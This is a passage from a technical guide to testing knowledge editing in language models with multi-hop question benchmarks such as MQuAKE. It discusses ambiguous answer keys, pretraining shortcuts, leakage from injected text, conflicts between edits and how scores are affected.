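One edit changes the filming locations of *Christine* from Los Angeles to San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. The film *Pacific Heights* keeps its two locations, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The question asks for the places where both films were shot, so the edit changes the correct answer from Los Angeles to Los Angeles and San Francisco. A model has to keep the old answer, add a new one and leave out New York. But one of the question's three wordings asks only where the two films were filmed, and a reasonable person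 might list New York as well. Questions about what two sets have in common need more careful wording than questions about a single chain.

A question can also have several valid answers because facts change over time. To measure what the unedited models knew, Zhong and colleagues accepted outdated answers on MQuAKE-T, using a list of up to ten office-holders that GPT-3.5 supplied for each question. This avoids marking an old model wrong for naming a former president. Using the same list after the edit would be a mistake, because a model could then get credit for giving the replaced answer.

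### Consequences that a false fact leaves open

Even with single-object relations, a false fact may not determine what else has to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The two could both be American, both be Canadian, or both be from another country. Ordinary-looking edits have the same problem. If the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is no particular address that a model should give instead.

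In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty to the fact that a bare triple does not specify what they call the deduction anchor, the set of old facts that stay true during the edit. They told models that one city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The statement could mean that the first city had moved, that the second had, or that a border had changed. The models became less certain of their answers, and certainty appeared to drop more in models that reason better.

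In such cases, MQuAKE follows the convention that every fact the test does not edit stays as it is in Wikidata. This gives each chain a definite answer, but not always the most sensible one. In the WALL-E example, the employer of James Watt, an eighteenth-century engineer, remains the University of Glasgow. A model could reasonably infer that Watt worked for Pixar if he created a Pixar film, and so answer "Emeryville". The benchmark would mark that answer wrong and could not distinguish it from the answer of a model that had ignored the edit.

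Injecting an event instead of a bare fact can reduce the ambiguity. Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to filter out edits that could never happen as future events and to describe how each remaining edit came about. They also included questions that the description leaves open, for which the correct answer is "I don't know". Gao and colleagues similarly turned each edit into a short news story. The longer text gives the model more information about what has changed, but it is also more likely to give away the answer.

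Hase and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by training a small model from scratch on generated sentences and calculating what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit. This gives an exact standard for models built for the purpose, but a tester working with an existing model cannot reconstruct its full training data. In practice, the tester can instead choose a second hop that the edit gives no reason to doubt. For example, Rishi Sunak was married to Akshata Murty before he became Prime Minister, and his appointment did not change that.

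## Leakage from pretraining: reaching an answer without using the chain

A model can answer a multi-hop question without following the chain of facts that determines the right answer. Its pretraining data covers a great deal about Britain, its prime ministers and their families, and what it learned from that data may take it directly from the question to an answer. This shortcut can make an injection look worse than it is if it leads to the old answer, or better than it is if it leads to the new one.

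### Two shortcuts

A model can bypass the chain through a shortcut that links the head entity directly to the answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about which continent will host the next Olympic Games. The model should identify the host country and then its continent. But if pretraining text about the next Games often mentioned Asia, the model may have stored that connection as a separate fact. They write it as a single triple, (s₁, r_mul, oₙ), where r_mul combines the relations r₁ → … → rₙ. Without an edit, the shortcut and the chain give the same answer. If an edit moves the Games from Japan to France, the chain leads to Europe, but the shortcut still leads to Asia because it doesn't include the host country.

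The other shortcut is to guess a common answer from the wording of the relations alone. "English" is a decent guess for the language of almost anyone's country of citizenship. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) tests for such guesses by deleting the name from questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" If a model still answers "Ottawa", it did not need any facts about Harper to reach that answer.

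A tester who knows exactly what a model was trained on can calculate the accuracy it could reach with each shortcut. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) does this for models trained on facts from a knowledge graph. In 528 of 6,133 two-hop validation questions, a single fact in the graph also linked the head directly to the answer, so such links could account for an accuracy of at most 8.6%. This limit is generous, because a head may have links to several entities and the model would have to pick the right one. For the second shortcut, the paper calculates the accuracy of always answering with the most common entity of the right type for the second relation.

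A description can also be so familiar that it works as a name. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, points out that writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the "17th US president" that a model may identify him as it reads the phrase. The question "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" is then close to a single-hop question. Models trained while Boris Johnson was in office may have linked "the British Prime Minister" to him in a similar way.

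### False failures and false passes

With a counterfactual edit, the shortcut from head to answer normally leads to the old answer. Suppose a model has learned that Rishi Sunak is Prime Minister and could combine that fact with others, but still strongly associates the office with Carrie Johnson. When asked who the Prime Minister's spouse is, it answers "Carrie Johnson", and the tester counts a failure. This is a false failure for the injection, because the old association caused the wrong answer.

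Old associations can keep a model from using a new fact even on a single-hop question. *LMEnt* (2025) gave models false facts in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital of France, and counted a success when the model then completed "The capital of France is" with "Rome". Success was highest where the subject and the original answer had rarely occurred together in training. Models also adopted the false answer more readily when the association between the subject and the new answer was weak.

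When the injected fact is a real update, a newer model may already know it, as Zhong and colleagues suspected of Vicuna. This is a form of contamination (test material in the training data), and it produces false passes. Later researchers have been less careful. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used MQuAKE-T to test Llama 3 models, which came out a year after the later of the dataset's two Wikidata snapshots. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MQuAKE-T and 53.2% on the counterfactual questions. Earlier exposure to the real changes may explain part of that difference, although the counterfactual chains are also longer and often contain several edits.

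The tester can catch the most obvious cases by asking the unedited model both the recall question and the chained question, and dropping the item if either produces the new answer. This check misses cases where the model was trained on text about both Johnson and Sunak but still answers "Johnson". Injecting "Rishi Sunak" might then only make the model more likely to use a fact that it had already connected with Akshata Murty.

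Publishing a benchmark also risks putting its answers in later models' training data. MQuAKE's questions and answers are on GitHub, so a newer model may have been trained on even the counterfactual ones. Greenblatt removed the datasets for related experiments from the public code and asked readers not to post them.

| Injected fact | Where a shortcut from the head tends to lead | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
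| Counterfactual edit | Old answer | False failure |
| Real update, model trained before the change | Old answer | False failure |
| Real update, model trained after the change | New answer | False pass |
| Fact about an invented head entity | Nowhere | None by this route |

Guessing from the relation's wording can cause either error, whatever the kind of fact. If an edit makes a French actor Australian and the question asks for the official language of the actor's country, a model that ignores the edit and guesses "English" passes. If the edit instead makes an Australian actor French, the same guess fails.

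Shortcuts also distort the own-knowledge baseline. Suppose an unedited model answers 40 of 100 chains correctly, 15 of them only because a shortcut leads to the old answer. After the edits, those 15 shortcuts lead to wrong answers, so the model will answer only 25 chains correctly even if it combines the new facts as well as it combined the old ones. The tester might blame the editing method for the 15-point drop.

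### How common shortcuts are in MQuAKE

Ju and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the older 3,000-chain subset of MQuAKE-CF. They reasoned that a model probably connects two names that appear in the same paragraph, so they searched English Wikipedia for each chain's head entity and original answer. The two appeared together at least once for more than two thirds of the chains, and more than 10,000 times for some. The Wikipedia counts had a correlation of 0.74 with counts from a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, an open collection of training text.

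One question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and "Twitter" and "United States of America" occurred together 35,435 times. By contrast, "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never occurred together, so a model asked for the head of state of Rivers's country would probably have to work out the country first.

Some of the counts seem too high, however. The paper reports that Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer has its headquarters, occur together 25,834 times in Wikipedia. A plain text search may have matched "Fanta" inside "Fantasy". The share of chains with a real connection could therefore be smaller than two thirds.

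The researchers then edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with MEND, ROME and MEMIT. They asked each chained question in all three wordings, after 16 worked examples and without chain of thought, and sorted the failures into three groups. If the model failed a single-hop question, they attributed the failure to the edit. If it answered all the single-hop questions correctly but still gave the old answer to the chained question, they called this a shortcut failure. The third group contained all other wrong answers.

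Depending on the model and method, 15% to 24% of chains had a shortcut failure on at least one wording, and 9% to 12% had one on all three wordings. The paper summarizes this as about 20% of failures, but its percentages are shares of all 3,000 chains. Other wrong answers were more common, occurring on at least one wording for 39% to 58% of chains.

### Other reasons for an old answer

A model can give the old answer without taking a shortcut. If the edit did not take effect inside the longer question, the model may follow the chain from the old fact, from the United Kingdom to Boris Johnson to Carrie Johnson. This is especially likely with last-hop edits, where the question does not name the edited subject. The output is "Carrie Johnson" either way, so the classification by Ju and colleagues counts both routes as shortcuts.

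The paper's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. It reports separate figures for chains whose head and answer occurred together more than ten times. Those percentages imply 1,053 such chains, which leaves 1,947 with ten or fewer joint occurrences.

| Model and method | Old answer, more than 10 joint occurrences | Old answer, 10 or fewer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8% | 15.3% |
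| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEND | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 32.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 29.3% | 17.5% |

Old answers are clearly more common when the two names often occur together, which supports the idea of shortcuts. But they are also fairly common when the names rarely or never do. If the right-hand column shows how often old answers arise for other reasons, then shortcuts explain only the excess in the middle column, which is 2% to 5% of all 3,000 chains. The true figure could be higher, since some rarely paired names may have shortcuts too, but 20% is still hard to defend as more than an upper estimate.

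Ju and colleagues also looked for signs of shortcuts in GPT-J's neurons. They identified the neurons that contributed most to each answer by raising each neuron's activity step by step from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the answer's probability. A model that follows a chain should use many of the same neurons for the chained question as for its separate hops. The overlap was 3.4% for chains with ten or fewer joint occurrences and 2.9% for the others, and slightly higher in both groups when the model used chain of thought. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and with overlaps this low, the measure seems to capture little of what the questions have in common.

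In a more direct test, the researchers zeroed the neurons important to the chained question in the 1,053 chains with frequent joint occurrences. Shortcut failures fell from 29–32% to 21–25% of those chains in Llama 2, and by 0.5 to 4 points in GPT-J. The share of chains with at least one correct answer barely changed (−1.2 to +2.7 points). Removing the old answer therefore mostly led to a different wrong answer, so shortcuts were not the main reason these models failed to use their edits.

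The study covers only two small models, from 2021 and 2023, and uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for much larger pretraining data. Ju and colleagues acknowledge both limits, which apply to most attempts to trace shortcuts back to training text.

Yao and colleagues collected two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even without the first relation. For example, when asked for the capital of the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model can say "Paris" without being told that the country is the one where the tower stands. They then edited the first hop with AlphaEdit. If the model had been relying on a link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, it should have kept saying "Paris", but in about 65% of cases it gave the new answer to the full question.

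Yao and colleagues conclude that the model often fills in the missing relation and follows the chain, which suggests that not every suspected shortcut is real. Consistent with this, Ju and colleagues found that when the head and original answer frequently occurred together, edits succeeded more often, even though they also produced more old answers. Familiar entities may be easier to reason about. But Yao and colleagues do not say how many cases they tested or how often the same edits worked for questions without a suspected shortcut. The 65% also can't be assumed to hold for harder questions, since AlphaEdit scored only about 10% on MQuAKE-CF with the same model.

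### SOCRATES: two-hop questions without shortcuts

If shortcuts inflate the baseline, a tester needs to know how well models combine facts without them. Sohee Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset in 2024 to measure this. It contains 7,232 questions about real facts and involves no injection, so it tests the ability a model would need to combine an injected fact with others.

One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The chain goes from Johansson to 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, so text about her often mentions the United States, and the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. A model could use either shortcut to reach the right answer without knowing her year of birth.

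SOCRATES has requirements meant to exclude questions that a model can answer without using the chain. The head and the answer must not appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from open training corpora. The model must not be able to guess the answer from part of the question or from a partial match in the names. It must know both separate facts and answer the combined question directly.

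The main measure, latent composability, is the share of these questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both facts. It is the complement of the compositionality gap. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Models did far better overall with chain of thought, so they could combine these facts when they wrote out the intermediate step.

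The difference between countries and years matters when testing injected facts. A model that can hardly ever use a year as an unwritten bridge will fail a chain through an injected year of birth, even if it has learned the date well. The baseline should therefore use the same kind of bridge as the injected facts, and an average over several kinds can be misleading.

The SOCRATES scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are better at answering directly. Greenblatt's two-hop questions mostly have numbers or years as their bridges. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60% of them correctly with meaningless filler text after the question, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The questions differ from those in SOCRATES, but it is no longer safe to assume that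 models fail 94% of the time when the bridge is a year.

### Filtering the chains

A tester can remove many shortcuts before injecting any facts. The checks below start with the model's behaviour, which the tester can inspect even without access to the pretraining data.

1. Delete the head entity from the question, then restore it and delete the first relation. Put both versions to the unedited model, using grammatical wording where possible. For Stephen Harper, the second version would be "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" If either version produces the old answer, the chain is prone to false failures, and if it produces the new answer, to false passes. This check misses fused facts that need both parts of the question. A model may have memorized who the British Prime Minister's wife is and still give no useful answer when the country or the office is missing. It also removes some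 sound chains, because the model may supply the missing relation itself, as Yao and colleagues found.

2. Search open corpora for documents that contain both the head and the answer, and do so for the old answer and the new one. The search should match whole names and include common alternatives such as "UK" and "Britain". When the pretraining data are closed, finding no match is only indirect evidence, because the developer may have used books, licensed articles, translations or text written by other models. A joint occurrence does not prove that the model learned a link either, so a strict filter throws away usable chains and favours obscure ones. Models with published training data avoid the first problem.

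3. Drop chains whose ends have a direct link in a knowledge graph. Detkov and colleagues apply this to every pair of entities in a chain that are not neighbours, which also prevents a model from skipping a hop in the middle. The running example would probably not survive, because Carrie Johnson is a British citizen and a citizenship record would connect her to the United Kingdom. This filter needs no training data, but it finds only the links that someone has entered in the graph. Many articles could mention Fanta and Atlanta together without Wikidata containing any statement that connects them.

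4. Drop chains in which one name reveals another. Detkov and colleagues remove a chain if any entity appears in the name of an earlier one, which would rule out going from the University of Glasgow to Glasgow. A model that reaches the university can get the city by copying a word. Closed pretraining data make no difference to this check, but it misses hints that are not literal matches. "Yulia Lipnitskaya" suggests Russian as a language to a model that knows nothing else about her.

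5. Replace real names with invented ones, and add decoy chains if the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues give every entity in the prompt an invented name and mix in 16 other chains with the same relations. Without decoys, a model could answer a question about a city by picking the only city in the text. For facts in the weights, Balesni and colleagues use invented people as head entities for the same reason. Invented names are the best protection when nobody outside the developer knows what the model has read, but they do not prevent guesses from relation wording. An invented name can also coincide with a real one, and it stops being new to models once the test is online and a developer trains on it.

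## Leakage from the injected text and conflicts between edits

A model can learn new shortcuts from the injected text even after testers filter out shortcuts from pretraining. The text that injects a fact can also link the head entity to the answer, even when every name in it is invented. When a tester injects many facts into one model, an edit made for one question can change the correct answer to another.

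### Both facts in one document

Balesni and colleagues showed how much the arrangement of the training text matters. They trained models on invented chains of facts, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. When the two facts of a chain were in separate documents, the models recalled both but did no better than chance on direct questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers then retrained Llama 3 8B with both facts in the same document, always with the marriage first, and its direct answers to chained questions it had not seen in training rose above chance.

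The likely reason is the order of the names, though Balesni and colleagues offer this as speculation. In a document that says Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing, "Russ" comes before "Showing", so training can teach the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". In separate documents, "Russ" helps to predict only "Hay". Putting the birthplace first, so that "Showing" comes before "Russ", could test this. If accuracy then fell back to chance, a direct link between the two names would be the better explanation.

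Balesni and colleagues count the result as latent two-hop reasoning. But if their explanation is right, the model used a shortcut, and the same result after an injection would be a false pass.

Separating the two facts within the document did not reliably remove the effect. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers inserted sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing. It fell when they inserted facts about three other couples, and dropped to chance with ten other couples. Even then, the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers than to random ones, so a weak link can remain when accuracy is at chance.

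Ordinary writing often puts related facts together. A news story about the new British Prime Minister might say that Rishi Sunak arrived at Downing Street with his wife, Akshata Murty. The story would then include the answer to the two-hop question "Who is the British Prime Minister's spouse?", which the text for a first-hop edit normally leaves out.

### Generated text that contains the answer

Testers often have a language model write the paraphrases, stories or practice questions that inject a fact. That model has usually learned the second-hop fact too, and may include it as a realistic detail. For example, Gemini 3 wrote the stories that Gao and colleagues used for MQuAKE-CF, and it could have included the answer to a test question by adding a true fact about a new object.

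A leaked answer can appear without the bridge. Karmim and colleagues deliberately trained some of their small models on statements that combined two facts. One version was "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and another omitted Delia Crane's name. A tester who searched only for the bridge and the answer together would miss the shorter version, even though it states the combined fact in full.

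Shi's results suggest how much such leaks can raise a score. The answers to 31 of the first-hop questions, 15% of the test, appeared in the edit sentences or paraphrases, in phrases such as "which Asian country" and "University of Paris". Plain fine-tuning scored about 30% on all the first-hop questions but only 20% to 22% without these 31. These figures imply that the fine-tuned models answered roughly 24 to 28 of the 31 correctly, which is about two fifths of all their correct answers.

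The 31 chains were only slightly easier to begin with. Judging by their scores, the unedited models correctly answered about 60% of them with the original facts, compared with 50% to 53% of the other chains.

Practice questions create the same risk. CaKE trains on questions and reasoning that a language model writes for each edit. Shi found that CaKE's gains over plain fine-tuning came entirely from questions whose answers were already in the training text.

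BRACE, another fine-tuning method that Shi tested, adds descriptions to the bridge entity, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". Its developers check that none of the descriptions contains the final entity of a chain. In their experiments that entity is part of a false fact, so a true description could not reveal it. Shi used questions with real answers, which the descriptions often revealed. For one question with the answer "Asia", BRACE described the bridge entity as "the East Asian island nation Taiwan".

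Shi therefore dropped every description and every added fact that contained the answer, an alias of it or a word with the same stem. After this filter, BRACE's training text contained the answers to 31 questions, the same 31 as the text for plain fine-tuning. The filter removed the leaks from the added material but left those in the original paraphrases.

### How to search the injected text

A tester can run a similar check on any training set, and unlike a search of pretraining data, the check can cover everything used to inject the facts.

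1. List the head, the new answer and the old answer for each question, with their aliases and related words. A search for "France" should include "French", which simple stemming would miss. Parts of names matter too. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), the paper behind SOCRATES, gives the example of the University of Washington and the American national anthem. Text is likely to mention "Washington" near "The Star-Spangled Banner" even if it never mentions the university.

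2. Search for each new answer in the edit sentences, paraphrases, documents, practice questions and any worked examples in the prompt. If one model receives many edits, search the text for all of them. This step is informative only when the last fact in the chain is unedited, since a last-hop edit always puts the answer in the text.

3. Search for the head and the new answer in the same document or training example, and record which comes first. If the head comes first, the text could teach the model the direct link that Balesni and colleagues describe.

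4. Repeat the search with the old answer. A story that compares the Sunaks with Boris and Carrie Johnson could strengthen the link from the office to Carrie Johnson and cause a false failure.

5. Read the matches, then remove the sentence or report the affected questions separately.

| Result of the search | How to treat a correct answer |
|---|---|
| New answer absent from the injected text | The text did not supply the answer by name |
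| New answer present, but never with the head | Possible leak, because training may have made the word more likely in general |
| Head and new answer in the same document | Likely leak, so leave the question out of the main score |

A search for names misses passages that identify someone by description. For example, a document could describe the Prime Minister's wife as the daughter of a founder of Infosys, which identifies Murty without naming her. For a large set of generated documents, the tester can have a second language model look for passages that answer a test question, then read a sample by hand.

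### When one edit changes another question's answer

Even if each question's own text is clean, edits can conflict once they are in the same model. In MQuAKE, a case consists of a chain, its edits and three wordings of the question. Researchers often pick some of the cases at random, inject all their edits together and leave the remaining cases unedited. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, checked whether the listed answers remain correct when the edits are combined in this way. (Shaochen Zhong, who led this audit, is not the Zexuan Zhong who led the work on MQuAKE.)

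Cases 126 and 482, for example, both ask about the country where the Indian actor Kamal Haasan is a citizen. Case 126 asks for its continent, and case 482 asks for its capital. The original answers are Asia and New Delhi. An edit in case 482 makes Haasan a citizen of the United States. If the tester injects this edit but treats case 126 as unedited, a model that uses the new fact will answer "North America" to case 126. The listed answer is still "Asia", so the model is marked wrong because it used the edit.

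Two edited cases can conflict in the same way. One edit makes Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien, the official language of Helsinki. Another edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, and its question asks who created the official language of the city where the game developer Housemarque has its headquarters. That city is Helsinki, so the listed answer is Shakespeare. With both edits in place, however, Helsinki's official language is Black Speech, and the answer becomes Tolkien.

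The Ford Mustang cases conflict more directly. Case 2566 changes the car's manufacturer from Ford to Nintendo, while cases 231 and 2707 change it to Fiat, so no model can satisfy all three. *K-Edit* (2025) describes a rule for a large subset of CounterFact that allows only one edit per subject and relation. That rule would prevent this conflict, but not the ones over Haasan or Helsinki, where an edit changes a fact that the other case leaves unchanged.

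The Ford Mustang question is the only direct conflict in the original 3,000-case subset, MQuAKE-CF-3K, but indirect conflicts are very common. The table gives the audit's counts for this subset, with percentages calculated from them.

| Cases edited | Unedited cases affected | Edited cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,013 (69% of unedited cases) | 14 (14% of edited cases) |
| 1,000 | 1,772 (89%) | 265 (27%) |
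| 2,000 | 910 (91%) | 619 (31%) |
| 3,000 | None left to affect | 998 (33%) |

A hundred cases can affect two thirds of the dataset because many of its chains share facts, as they use only 37 relations and favour common entities. Conflicts also occur outside MQuAKE. When Zhong, Lu and colleagues pooled the edits from Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, which was designed to test one edit at a time, they had to resolve 23 direct conflicts and 124 indirect ones.

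Affected unedited cases matter only if the tester scores them. Zhong and colleagues, who built MQuAKE, scored only the edited cases, as most later papers do, so the 2,013 affected unedited cases did not distort their results. The 998 affected edited cases could distort results whenever researchers injected all the edits together. The audit's abstract says that "up to 33% or 76%" of MQuAKE is corrupted. The 76% is for MQuAKE-T with 100 edited cases, and it also applies only when the tester scores the unedited cases.

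These counts are also best read as upper limits on the number of wrong answers in the key, because the audit flags a case whenever another case's edit changes one of its facts, even if the final answer stays the same. For example, if the edit had made Haasan a citizen of Japan, the answer to the continent question would still be Asia.

Unedited cases are still worth scoring because they show whether a method applies edits where it shouldn't. For example, MeLLo got a question about the Indian film *Premam* wrong because it retrieved an edit that placed the origin of Carnatic music in Poland. It then looked for the capital of Poland instead of India's. A score based only on edited cases would not include this error.

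Injecting each case's edits separately, as Shi does, avoids conflicts between cases. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) similarly keeps edits from different cases separate in an external graph. But the test then no longer measures how well a method works with thousands of edits at once.

### Incomplete and duplicate questions

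The audit also found 672 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K in which all three wordings leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three questions ask only for Mohler's religion. An edit that gives him a new employer may change the listed answer without changing the answer to the question as written.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues found these cases by checking each question against lists of synonyms for its relations. A question that used a valid synonym missing from the lists would fail the check, so the count may be somewhat high. The audit found only four duplicates in the same subset.

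### What the repairs fix

Zhong, Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite all the questions, removed the duplicates, and changed the minority edit in each direct conflict to match the majority. They offer two solutions for the indirect conflicts.

**Masking** temporarily removes an edit that conflicts with the case being scored. For case 126, it would hide the edit to Haasan's citizenship, so "Asia" would be correct again. It hides at most one edit per hop, a small share of the 1,171 different edits in 1,000 edited cases. But masking works only for methods that store edits outside the model, because a tester can't take a fact out of the weights for one question and put it back for the next.

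A set of 6,334 cases from the larger MQuAKE-CF is free of such conflicts without masking, so it also suits weight edits. However, the selection changed what the test measures, because it discarded only cases with at least one unedited fact, the kind of fact that another case's edit can disturb. Every fact in the chain is edited in 3,668 of the remaining cases, or 58%, compared with 40% in the full repaired dataset. Well over half of the set therefore consists of last-hop edits, which need a separate score.

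The original MQuAKE team confirmed the auditors' findings before releasing its revised subset, MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2. DeepEdit had already dropped the 998 conflicting cases to make MQuAKE-2002.

| Version | Problems repaired | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-2002 | Conflicts between edited cases | Affected unedited cases, incomplete questions, duplicates; a third of the cases are gone |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2 | Conflicts between edited cases | 1,591 affected unedited cases at 1,000 edits, 633 incomplete questions, 17 duplicates |
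| Remastered, with masking | All the problems found in the audit | Unsuitable for weight edits |
| Remastered, 6,334 cases | All the problems found in the audit | Mostly fully edited chains, few long chains with a single edit |

All four versions are smaller or different tests, so their scores are not interchangeable. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) rejects the 3,000-case subset because of its conflicts and uses MQuAKE-2002, as does *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) uses the remastered data. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports testing on all 3,000 entries of MQuAKE-CF, which could mean either the original subset or v2.

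Someone building a new test can instead recalculate every answer after choosing the edits. Let E be the set of all injected edits, and let f(s, r) be the new object if E contains an edit for subject s and relation r, and the original object otherwise. For a chain with head e₀ and relations r₁, …, rₙ, each step gives eᵢ = f(eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), and the answer is eₙ.

This method gives "North America" for case 126 and "Tolkien" for the Housemarque question. It fails for the Ford Mustang because E contains two new objects for the same subject and relation, so the tester has to drop one of those edits. The method works for both weight edits and external storage. However, it changes which edits a case tests, since the Housemarque chain no longer uses the edit about Shakespeare. The tester should therefore record the edits each chain uses and check that the model knows the unedited facts in the new chain.

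### How the errors affected scores

Zhong, Lu and colleagues compared the versions using Vicuna-7B with 1,000 edited cases, and scored both edited and unedited ones. They tested MeLLo and their own method, GWalk, which looks up edits in a graph.

| Method | Original subset | v2 | Remastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWalk | 36.1% | 41.0% | 57.4% |
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.1% | 14.6% |

The repairs raise GWalk's score by 21 points and hardly change MeLLo's. A method lost points because of the faulty answer key only when it followed the edits, which MeLLo rarely did. The errors therefore hid much of the difference between the two methods, though they did not reverse the ranking.

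The weaker method sometimes gains more. On MQuAKE-T with all cases edited, MeLLo rose from 30.8% to 44.4%, while GWalk rose from 46.4% to 54.9%. Only one of these cases had a conflict, so the gains probably came mainly from the rewritten questions.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Zhong, Lu and colleagues fixed one type of error at a time. Fixing only the conflicts between edited cases raised GWalk's accuracy on those cases from 38% to 70% with 100 edited cases, from 41% to 74% with 1,000 and from 40% to 71% with 3,000. Yet the audit had found such conflicts in only 14 of 100 edited cases, so correcting them could add at most 14 points, not 32. Something else must have differed between the runs. According to the paper, the data behind its results differ slightly from the final release, which may partly explain the gap.

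### Methods fitted to the benchmark

Even with a correct answer key, a score can mislead if a method was trained on similar questions or can look up part of the answer. PokeMQA, which also stores edits outside the model, trains some of its components on the 6,218 MQuAKE-CF cases that are not in the 3,000-case subset. Those cases have different questions but use the same 37 relations and often the same entities. GLAME can look up unedited hops in Wikidata, the source of MQuAKE's answer key, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model could combine the new fact with its own knowledge.

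Zhong, Lu and colleagues leave open whether these choices gave either method an unfair advantage, but their results for the 6,334-case set provide some evidence about PokeMQA. With Vicuna-7B and all cases edited, they report accuracy separately for the cases set aside for training and for testing.

| Method | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA | 30.8% | 3.3% |
| MeLLo | 7.7% | 4.6% |
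| GWalk | 62.1% | 44.6% |

MeLLo and GWalk do not train on any of the cases, so their lower test scores suggest that the test cases were harder. But PokeMQA's accuracy fell by a factor of more than nine, compared with less than two for the other methods. With Mistral 7B, PokeMQA's accuracy fell almost sevenfold. Such large drops would be expected if PokeMQA had learned patterns specific to its training cases. GLAME's code was not public, so the audit has no comparable result for it.

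To guard against this kind of fitting, testers should keep whole relations out of a method's training data, not just individual questions. Shi's method, for example, uses a language model to describe each relation, and the worked examples in its prompt come from relations outside the benchmarks. Testers should also evaluate any method that needs an external database on questions whose answers come from a different source.

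## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

Even with clean chains, two testers who ask the same edited model the same questions can report scores that differ by almost a factor of two. The score depends on what they ask before the injection, how they let the model answer, and what they count as correct.

### The order of a test run

The table lists the questions for the edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as head of government.

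| Step | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single hops, before the injection | Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom? Who is Boris Johnson married to? Who is Rishi Sunak married to? | Boris Johnson; Carrie Johnson; Akshata Murty |
| 2. Original chain, before the injection | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Carrie Johnson |
| 3. Single hops, after the injection | Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom? Who is Rishi Sunak married to? | Rishi Sunak; Akshata Murty |
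| 4. Changed chain, after the injection | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Akshata Murty |
| 5. Untouched facts, before and after | Who is the Prime Minister of Canada? What is the capital of Peru? | The same correct answers both times |

Step 1 covers the hops of both chains, because the model needs the old ones for the baseline and the new ones for the test. It also exposes outdated answer keys. For example, one edit changes the Fireballs' country of origin to England, and Shi lists "Elizabeth II" as a correct answer to the question about that country's head of state. A newer model might answer "Charles III" and be marked wrong. It would also be marked wrong on the single-hop question about England's head of state, so the tester would know to correct the key before blaming the injection.

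The output from step 2 is worth scoring twice. Matching it against "Carrie Johnson" gives the own-knowledge baseline, and matching it against "Akshata Murty" shows how often the model gives the new answer before the new fact is injected.

For step 5, Shi counts only the questions that the unedited model answered correctly and reports the share that the edited model still gets right. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B kept 83% of unrelated facts but only 42% of facts with the same relation as the edit, so a test needs both kinds of fact.

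The tester should put each question in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the answer to the recall question stays in the prompt, and the chained question no longer depends on the injected fact alone. When testing edits one at a time, the tester also has to restore the original weights between cases.

### What each answer format measures

Asking for a direct answer tests whether the model can combine facts internally, while allowing chain of thought tests only whether it recalls the new fact at the right step and continues from it. With a lookup method such as MeLLo, the score covers a whole system, which can fail by splitting the question badly, retrieving the wrong fact or ignoring the right one. A drop in the score could look like a failure of reasoning unless retrieval is also measured separately, as Zhong and colleagues did. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo retrieved every edit a question needed in 88.1%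 of cases when the store held only that case's edits, but in 59.7% when it held the edits for all 3,000 cases.

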